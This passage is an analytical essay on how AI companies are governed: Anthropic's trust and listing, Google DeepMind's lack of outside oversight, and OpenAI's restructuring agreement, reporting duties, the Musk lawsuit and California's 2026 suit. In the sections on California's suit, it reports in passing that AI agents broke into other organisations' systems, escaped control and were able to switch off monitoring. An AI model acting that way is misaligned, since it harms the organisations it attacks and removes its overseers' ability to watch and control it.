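Employees could be a good safeguard. They understand the technology, and many joined because of the mission, so they might not support founders who wanted to abandon it. But they also hold a great deal of Anthropic stock, so they are least likely to act as a check when the trust wants to stop something that would make both them and the founders much richer.

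The arrangement protects the mission much better from outside investors than from insiders. A hedge fund that wanted faster releases couldn't elect or remove a director over the founders' objection. That protection is valuable because a newly listed company faces such pressure every quarter. The founders may care more about safety than any trustee does, but the trust can't reliably stop them if they change their minds or talk themselves into one risky launch after another.

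The balance will shift as the founders leave. Their special share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of them for 90 days. Public stockholders would then elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose, and the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. The trust could therefore be most powerful in the 2040s, but its trustees may well face their most important decisions in the next few years, while the founders are still in charge.

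### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has no body comparable to either. It is part of Google, whose parent, Alphabet, has an ordinary board. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the stockholder votes, much like Anthropic's founders, but Alphabet has no trust or charity alongside them. Inside Google DeepMind, a council of senior staff reviews projects and releases. Its members work for the company, and their managers can overrule them.

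When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they reportedly made the sale conditional on an ethics board, whose members Google never named. The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that an agreement would give that board control over any AGI that DeepMind built. The founders also spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google's main argument was that it was paying for the research and didn't want to give up control of the results, which was reasonable from a stockholder's point of view.

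Two other attempts were public. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of outside reviewers for its work with British hospitals. The reviewers could see documents, question staff, commission their own investigations and publish their findings, and they criticised the company in print. The panel ended after DeepMind announced in 2018 that its health team would move to Google. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-person outside council to advise it on AI ethics. Employees objected to one member's views on transgender people and immigration, and Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

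Google has therefore been free to change its promises on its own. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Nobody outside Google's management had to approve the change, and nobody had a legal duty to ask whether it was good for humanity. The change may still have been defensible, since democratic governments also need AI for defence.

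Alphabet can argue that it needs such a body less than its rivals do. It has long experience with regulators in many countries. It also earned about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, so it can afford to delay a model far more easily than a company that depends on selling models. That profit would be a good reason to expect caution if Alphabet's AI business were separate from its other businesses. But Google now uses its models in search, where a better chatbot could take away its users, so a delay could also threaten advertising.

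Alphabet could close the gap without copying OpenAI's structure or selling DeepMind. Its board could create a committee with its own technical staff and the power to delay a release for 30 days. The board could also write into Alphabet's certificate of incorporation that only a stockholder vote can dissolve the committee. Page and Brin together could still win that vote, but it would be public.

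## Public reports, regulators and lawsuits

When a board neglects its company's mission, outsiders can intervene only if they find out and have a legal right to do so. Most of the world's people have no such right. The table lists those who do.

| Who can act | On what grounds | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholders with enough shares | Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) failed to balance the interests they must serve | Mainly a change of course |
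| The attorney general of California or Delaware | The OpenAI Foundation neglected its charitable purpose or broke the restructuring agreements | Compliance, return of charitable assets, removal of directors |
| Any state's attorney general | A company misled or endangered the public | Penalties, refunds, changes in conduct |
| The Federal Trade Commission | A company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them | Mainly changes in conduct |
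| Some donors | A charity misused a gift made for a particular purpose | Return of the money to the charity |

### Reports on the public benefit

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires every PBC to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives and standards, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. It must cover the people the company materially affects as well as the benefit named in the certificate, so a report on satisfied customers alone wouldn't be enough.

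But directors choose their own standards, so a company whose models had broken into ten organisations' systems could adopt the share of victims notified within a month as its standard and report 100%. The statute sets no penalty for a late or empty statement. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic, too, has wide leeway in how it measures whether it is benefiting society.

Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, doesn't require a company's benefit report to be annual or public unless the company's own certificate or bylaws do. Some states require both, and Alnoor Ebrahim described the report that way in Claims Journal. The difference matters less once a company such as Anthropic is listed, because anybody can buy one share, receive the report and post it online.

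OpenAI isn't publicly listed, but the attorneys general obtained a stronger reporting duty. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General requires the for-profit company to publish "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission". The agreement doesn't specify any measures or an auditor, so a report containing only success stories might satisfy it. Because the reports must demonstrate progress, OpenAI couldn't write one that was both honest and compliant if it had moved away from its mission.

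OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, so the natural deadline for its first report was 28 October 2026. It does not appear to have published one by early December. OpenAI could argue that "annually" means once per calendar year, which would give it until 31 December. It could also argue that a report on a year can only be written after the year ends. The largest listed companies get 60 days after their financial year ends to file an annual report, and the same allowance would give OpenAI until late December.

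In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to cover eight topics in its first report. The public already knows a little about most of them.

| Topic | What OpenAI or others have made public |
|---|---|
| Which decisions count as "safety and security" | The rule, but not the contract that defines its scope |
| How the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has used its powers | Two requested delays, without dates or reasons; nothing on whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon |
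| The committee's money, staff and access to technology | No figures |
| What the committee knew about safety incidents, and when | Only that it oversees the Hugging Face investigation |
| How directors who sit on both boards handle conflicts | The training requirement, but no example of a conflict |
| How OpenAI would stop competing and assist a rival | The promise, but no plan |
| Whether the Foundation keeps its control after a stock market listing | Its present rights, but no assurance about a listing |
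| How the board decides which directors are independent | That the board decides, but not the standard it applies |

OpenAI could answer most of these questions in a few pages. None of the eight topics covers whether anyone is better off. A report covering all eight would show the public who controls OpenAI, but not whether poor countries are catching up in their use of ChatGPT or how quickly OpenAI warns the victims of its models.

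The attorney general can ask about those things directly. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the company must give it timely information about progress towards the mission. He could request the same few figures at each meeting and ask OpenAI to include them in its public report.

### The OpenAI Report Card

*OpenAI Report Card* is an audit by campaigners who had complained to California's attorney general about OpenAI's board in May 2026. It mixes documented facts with opinion, and the two deserve different weight.

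On control of the company, they conclude that OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". Documents support the claim about the minimum requirements. OpenAI had a year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano took that seat about seven weeks before the deadline. The claim about intent is a judgement. Two such directors out of eleven is a small number, but the attorneys general accepted it. Calling an appointment made seven weeks early "last minute" is unfair.

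The audit's most serious evidence concerns personal investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. Court filings from Elon Musk's lawsuit showed that Sam Altman held more than $2 billion in roughly nine such companies. About two months after signing the agreement with California, OpenAI entered a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally owned stock. The campaigners call this self-dealing, but establishing that would require finding out whether the three took part in the decision and whether OpenAI paid a fair price. A US House committee is investigating, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

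The campaigners' verdict on safety is weaker. They fault OpenAI for dismantling four safety teams since it removed safety from its mission during the restructuring, but OpenAI disbanded two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, before that change. They also claim that the California agreement requires the Foundation to staff the SSC properly, but it contains no such term. It requires the for-profit company to supply the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, so the Foundation doesn't breach that clause if it asks for nobody. The critics have found a real gap in the agreement rather than a breach of it.

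### What stockholders can do

In Delaware, stockholders can sue over a PBC board's failure to balance interests only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so 2% would have meant holding $35 billion of stock. Because the company is listed, $2 million is enough, or about 20,600 shares at that day's closing price. Many pension funds and wealthy individuals could qualify. So could many Anthropic employees, who hold about $44 million of stock each on average, though unexercised options may not count. Employees would also know best what the board had ignored.

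OpenAI's investors valued the company at about $852 billion in March 2026, according to Daiwa Institute of Research (2026). Because OpenAI is unlisted, plaintiffs would need to hold about $17 billion of its stock, an amount few investors apart from Microsoft and the Foundation can reach. If OpenAI listed its shares, the threshold would be more than 8,000 times lower.

Winning a lawsuit is much harder for a stockholder than bringing one. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose Anthropic releases a model after two weeks of testing, and a stockholder believes the board neglected the public. If the directors read and discussed a risk report, she would have to show that they had a conflict of interest or that no sensible person would have approved the release. The directors' stock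 ownership alone would not prove a conflict.

Even a successful plaintiff would rarely get money from the directors. Delaware allows companies to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Failing to balance competing interests properly doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the certificate provides otherwise. The stockholder could realistically hope for a court order making the board reconsider.

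The same rules protect a board that puts the public first. If Anthropic's directors delayed a model for two months and lost $3 billion in sales, an investor who objected would face the same obstacles.

Stockholders may achieve more by asking for records. Delaware lets a stockholder with a proper purpose inspect certain company documents, including minutes of board meetings, even if she owns less than 2% of the shares. Minutes that show an hour spent on pricing and no discussion of third parties would embarrass the company, whether or not the stockholder could use them to win a lawsuit.

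### What attorneys general can do

California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charities in the state. He can enforce a charity's founding documents and protect its assets, even if it is incorporated elsewhere. The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation, but it operates and holds assets in California, so both states supervise it. Neither Anthropic nor Google is a charity, so an attorney general could not have used these powers when Google dropped its pledge on weapons.

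Under OpenAI's restructuring agreement with California, the San Francisco Superior Court will settle disputes over the agreement, and OpenAI can't end it without the attorney general's written consent. If OpenAI plans a change of control or a new mission, the attorney general can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense.

The agreement sets no fines, so a court would probably just order OpenAI to do what it had promised. It binds only OpenAI and the attorney general, which means a ChatGPT user or a charity with a grievance would have trouble enforcing it. The attorney general gets 21 days' notice of major changes, but to stop one he would have to study a complicated transaction and persuade a judge within that time.

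He has one much bigger threat, which is to try to reopen the whole transaction if he finds that OpenAI hid an important fact. He agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out nothing material, and he reserved all his rights. But investors have since put more than $100 billion into the new company, and a judge would be very reluctant to undo the restructuring. Like a board's power to dismiss a chief executive, this threat is too drastic for ordinary disagreements.

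### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024 as a donor who had given OpenAI $38 million, rather than as a stockholder or regulator. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning property that its holders may use only for a stated charitable purpose, and that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by using it to build an $800 billion business. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the result to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

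Musk asked the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft hand their gains to the nonprofit. Michigan Public (2026) put the amount at up to $150 billion and SiliconANGLE (2026) at up to $180 billion, while Musk's expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. Musk also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit company dismantled.

OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had given the money without conditions, so there was no trust for him to enforce. Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped paying when they refused, and tried to make it part of Tesla. They said he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had founded a competitor, xAI.

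The trial lasted three weeks. Molo questioned Brockman about a journal from OpenAI's early years, in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. The entry is awkward for Brockman, though it seems to concern fairness to Musk more than duty to the public. More important for the mission, the public learned from the trial that the SSC had twice asked for a release to be delayed, and how much Altman had invested in OpenAI's business partners. Although the competitor's lawsuit failed, it produced better evidence about OpenAI's governance than OpenAI's own reporting had.

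On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue from the time he knew, or should have known, of the alleged wrong. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk dated the breach to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he blamed for the end of the cap on profits. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and said that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

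The verdict form reproduced by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not consider whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had breached it. They also did not consider Microsoft's role, or OpenAI's argument that Musk had forfeited his claim by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

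Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested he would have a hard time, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. If he won, the most likely result would be another trial, so a ruling on whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose could be years away.

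The deadline makes a mission hard to enforce, because organisations tend to abandon a purpose gradually. A donor who sues after the first small step may have too little evidence, but may miss the deadline by waiting until the change is obvious. California's attorney general is better placed because he has ten years to bring a claim over a charitable trust. He could challenge a change made in 2019 until 2029.

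### California's suit against OpenAI

When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed to OpenAI's restructuring, he said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Less than 13 months later, on 16 November 2026, he sued both the Foundation and the for-profit company over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents.

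California Attorney General Bonta had sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, only 47 days earlier. His complaint accuses OpenAI of answering with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents but admitted more than 80 losses of control to his office. If those counts measure the same thing, OpenAI had made only about a third of the cases public.

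He makes two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He argues that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

The nuisance claim suits third parties because they don't need to have bought anything or read any promise. California has used it successfully before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld most of a judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes although they knew it was dangerous, and the companies eventually agreed to pay $305 million. OpenAI will probably answer that it has already isolated its test systems, so there is nothing left to fix. Bonta can point to OpenAI's October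 admission that its agents were able to switch off monitoring.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and repay money it obtained improperly. He also asks for any profits from the alleged violations and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If it counts 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000. If it counts each customer who relied on a misleading assurance, and there were five million, they would owe $25 billion. The first amount would be small for OpenAI, so an order to change its practices may matter more.

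OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and will keep working with the attorney general. The first point is partly fair, since models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organisations, but it is a poor answer to the charge of deception, which is about what OpenAI told the public.

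#### Why the mission is missing

Bonta supervises the Foundation as a charity and has a signed agreement with it. But the two statutes he cites on the first page of his complaint are general laws that he could also use against other companies, such as a carmaker, and he doesn't need to show under either one that OpenAI promised to benefit humanity.

Bonta had good reasons to rely on the consumer law. A judge can compare the statement "we monitor our models" with OpenAI's records and decide whether it was misleading. If he argued instead that the directors had neglected the benefit of all humanity, OpenAI could reply that it has to test dangerous models to protect humanity, and the court would have to weigh one public good against another. The consumer law also carries penalties, which the restructuring agreement doesn't.

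The case supports the view that companies can be held to specific promises but mostly not to broad missions. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, as do the state laws that penalise them for breaking their own safety frameworks.

A court may still consider OpenAI's mission. Bonta can bring a separate claim under charity law, and he could get evidence for it from this case, because OpenAI will have to hand over internal documents if the case goes ahead. Those documents might show whether the SSC knew about the earlier escapes. Directors who ignored such warnings would have more to fear from a charity case than from a consumer case, because they could lose their board seats.

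Other regulators are using general powers too. Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack in a multistate letter of 4 August. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, as part of an investigation into whether leading AI companies are putting consumers at risk. The FTC can investigate Anthropic as easily as OpenAI because consumer law applies to companies of every legal form.

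### Does financial interest always win?

If the legal remedies are this weak, a company's structure might make no difference to what it does. Lévesque (2026) reaches roughly that conclusion in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She examines whether the different legal forms of Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI's changes of form, affect the companies' actions. She concludes that all three follow the market, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest", because the enormous cost of training and running AI systems makes every company depend on investors. She also considers how the missions could be enforced.

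A single clear exception would refute the claim, because it says "any." The table lists some decisions that cost OpenAI or Anthropic money, along with a commercial motive that could also explain each one.

| Decision | Cost | Possible commercial motive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays two models at the SSC's request | Later sales, by an unknown amount | The models may have had faults that customers would notice |
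| OpenAI stops reinforcement learning for two weeks and pauses work on Astra | Time in a close race | Another break-in would bring lawsuits and drive away customers |
| Anthropic stops selling to companies owned by Chinese firms | Hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, as an executive told the Financial Times in 2025 | Better relations with the American government |
| Anthropic holds Mythos Preview back from general release | Sales to everyone outside the programme | Goodwill among the large companies it admitted |
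| Anthropic gives 5% of its shares to its Public Benefit Fund | About $82 billion of stock | A better reputation before its listing, while it keeps control of the Fund |

Lévesque's claim is hard to refute because each commercial motive is plausible, and a sceptic can always suggest that a sacrifice will be profitable later. But if every sacrifice counts as disguised self-interest, the claim no longer predicts anything. The Chinese ban is probably the best counterexample, because Anthropic gave up a few percent of its revenue at the time and has kept the policy since. OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence because it came after a public scandal.

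The larger decisions fit her view much better. OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns when it needed their money. Anthropic replaced an unconditional promise not to release catastrophic models with conditions that depend on its rivals. Google withdrew its pledge on weapons while governments were spending more on military AI. The companies have reasonable arguments for all three changes, but each change made it easier to raise money, compete or sell. A more accurate finding would be that these companies accept delays and modest losses for their missions but weaken or drop promises that threaten their ability to keep up with rivals.

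The effect of legal form is harder to establish, because three companies are too few to separate the effect of a trust or a charity from the effects of different founders, products and finances. Alphabet could afford long delays but has no outside body to demand them, while Anthropic has such a body but had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's size and rivals changed at the same time as its legal form, so comparing the company before and after those changes doesn't isolate the effect of form either.

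Before deciding on each major release, a company could write down what it expected to earn from each option, and afterwards record which one it chose and why. An auditor could publish a summary after a year, once the figures were no longer commercially sensitive. If the company had chosen the most profitable option 40 times out of 40, it would be hard to argue that the mission had influenced its choices. OpenAI could start with the two releases that the SSC delayed, by giving the dates, reasons and estimated cost of the delays in its first annual report.
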